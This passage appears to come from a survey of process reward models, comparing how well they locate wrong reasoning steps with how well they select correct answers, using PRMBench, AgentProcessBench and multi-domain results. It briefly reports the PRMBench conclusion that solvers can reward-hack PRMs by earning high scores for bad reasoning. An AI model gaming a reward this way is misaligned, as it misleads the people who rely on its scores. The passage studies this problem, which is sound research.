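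This does not guarantee that selection is safe outside mathematics. The PRMs in *LSR-Ben* mostly missed errors, which is the kind of mistake that harms selection more. Real PRMs have an advantage over the simplified model, because a flawed solution can pass the threshold and still score below a correct one. But the formula also assumes that solutions are independent. If a solver repeats the same error in most of its attempts, a PRM that misses it once will probably miss it every time.

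### Step accuracy and selection across PRMs

*PRMBench* compared the two abilities directly. QwQ-32B-Preview generated eight solutions to each problem in four collections, and each PRM selected the solution whose step scores had the highest product. MMLU, the last collection below, covers general knowledge.

| Method of choosing | PRMScore | MATH | OlympiadBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 47.0 | 88.6 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
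| Llemma-PRM800k-7B | 52.0 | 87.4 | 58.3 | 90.0 |
| ReasonEval-34B | 60.5 | 86.9 | 56.9 | 90.0 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 65.1 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 89.3 | 60.5 | 90.0 |
| Majority vote | – | 71.8 | 40.3 | 85.8 |
| At least one of the eight is right | – | 96.2 | 79.8 | 96.7 |

The main analysis covers seven PRMs on MATH and OlympiadBench. It compares rankings using Somers' D, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. D between PRMScore and average selection accuracy was −0.05. Of the 21 possible pairs of PRMs, the one with the higher PRMScore selected answers more accurately in 10 and less accurately in 11. The PRMBench team concluded that step-level and outcome-level tests are inconsistent, and that PRMs are open to reward hacking, where a solver earns high scores for bad reasoning.

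A fuller comparison in the same paper weakens this conclusion. With 13 PRMs and all four collections, D rises to 0.28 and is positive for every collection, so PRMs that judge steps better do seem to select answers slightly better.

Neither value is strong evidence, because the PRMs hardly differ in how well they select answers. Their averages over the four collections range from 82.6% to 84.4%, so small chance differences could reverse the order of many pairs. The comparison also has no baseline that picks randomly among the eight solutions. The majority vote is a poor substitute here, since its score of 71.8% on MATH is suspiciously low. Equivalent answers written differently may have been counted as different votes.

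Results for prompted judges also suggest that the model that writes the solutions matters more than the method of choosing among them. MetaMath-7B, a small mathematics model, flagged 9.1% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, compared with 57.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But when the two models chose among solutions to 800 problems, MetaMath-7B reached 80.9% accuracy and Gemini 80.4%.

The relation looks much stronger when the models differ more in ability. In *AgentProcessBench*, judges that labelled steps more accurately were also better at predicting whether a run had succeeded, with a correlation of 0.81. The judges ranged from a 3-billion-parameter model to leading commercial models, so general ability probably drives both skills. Step labels also added useful information beyond the predicted outcome, since choosing among eight runs worked better when a judge first filtered them by predicted outcome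 and then used its step labels to choose among the rest.

Selection can be hard too, especially with long trajectories. The mathematics PRMs that chose among data-analysis runs did worse than a majority vote. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested prompted judges on the work of research agents. The judges were less accurate when they had to pick the one verified run from a group with four to seven flawed ones than when they compared it with a single flawed run. The drop was largest when they had to judge the process rather than the result. Some drop is inevitable, because the judge has to prefer the good run to every flawed one. If each comparison were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the judge would prefer the good run to all of five flawed ones only 59% of the time.

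### Step scoring and outcome scoring in fourteen domains

If selection doesn't require finding the error, a model that scores the whole solution might do as well as one that scores each step. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* tested this with a standard ORM, a standard PRM and a generative version of each. For mathematics, all four types were trained on PRM800K. For the 14 domains, they were trained on the MMLU-Pro solutions used to train VersaPRM, whose reported gains also come from selection. Within each setting, all four had the same base model.

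In mathematics, the standard PRM selected answers better than the standard ORM, as Lightman and colleagues had found. Across the 14 domains, the two standard models performed about equally well, the generative PRM did worse, and the generative ORM did best. The generative ORM also did best on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. All four types were trained on data from all 14 domains, so the main comparison measures the value of step scoring rather than transfer to new subjects.

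The paper's first explanation is that errors in step scores add up. If the score of a solution is the product of its step scores, its logarithm is a sum with one term per step. Let $e_t$ be the error in the logarithm of the score for step *t*. If these errors average zero, have variance *v* and are uncorrelated, then over *T* steps

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t\Big)^2\Big] = Tv$$

The paper proves that growth is at least linear under weaker assumptions, and that an ORM's error stays below a fixed bound. But that bound follows from an assumption about the ORM's variance, so the theorem doesn't show that length has no effect on real ORMs.

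Across the domains, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting was smaller where solutions were longer (correlation −0.61), but the standard PRM's gain was almost unrelated to length (−0.06). Length therefore doesn't explain why the standard PRM lost its advantage in selection, although its verdicts on whole solutions did get worse as solutions grew longer.

The second explanation concerns solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. The paper calls these "aha" solutions, after the moment when a solver notices its mistake, and they make up 15.3% of *ProcessBench*. PRMs did especially badly on them, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. The term also covers solutions that reached the right answer by luck rather than by correcting the mistake.

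When a solution reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, the outcome test counts accepting it as correct, whereas ProcessBench requires the model to flag the wrong step. A perfect error-finder would reject about half of the right-answer solutions in Omni-MATH, and the outcome test would count each rejection as a failure. Part of the PRMs' apparent weakness on the outcome test therefore comes from flagging wrong steps, which ProcessBench counts as correct.

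Label quality is the third explanation. The outcome labels came from comparing answers with a reference, but the step labels outside mathematics came from a language model, and about a quarter of them are probably wrong. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, the standard PRM's accuracy fell sharply. This noise hurt the generative PRM less, but filtering shrank that model's training set. The filter kept only written critiques that matched the step labels, which removed many long solutions and left 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM. Relabelling the steps with Gemini 2.0 Flash and relaxing the filter kept more examples but didn't improve answer selection.

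These results suggest that step scoring is worth using for selection when the labels are good. With noisy labels, outcome scoring is at least as good and needs no step labels. The generative ORM led, but it took about 100 times as long per solution as either standard model.

### Which uses need the location

| Use | What the PRM must get right | Needs the first wrong step? |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N selection | a solution with the right answer scores highest | no |
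| Guiding a solver step by step | the best next step scores above its rivals | no |
| Filtering solutions | flawed solutions fall below a threshold and flawless ones stay above it | no |
| Feedback to a solver or student | the flag falls on the mistake itself | yes |
| Step rewards in training | reward stops where the reasoning first fails | yes |
| Auditing a solution | the flag falls on the mistake, even if the answer is right | yes |

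Filtering doesn't require a PRM to locate the wrong step, but unlike ranking, it does require a threshold that works across different problems. A good best-of-N result therefore doesn't guarantee that a PRM can filter well.

When a PRM is used to give feedback, flagging the wrong step can be worse than flagging nothing. In solution D above, the flag would lead a student to recheck the price of half an hour, which was correct, when the mistake was leaving out the fixed fee.

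Selection tests cover auditing less than any other use, because they grade a choice by its final answer. A PRM that picks a solution with a right answer and a false step gets full credit. This can happen often on hard problems, and an auditor would want to know about these false steps.
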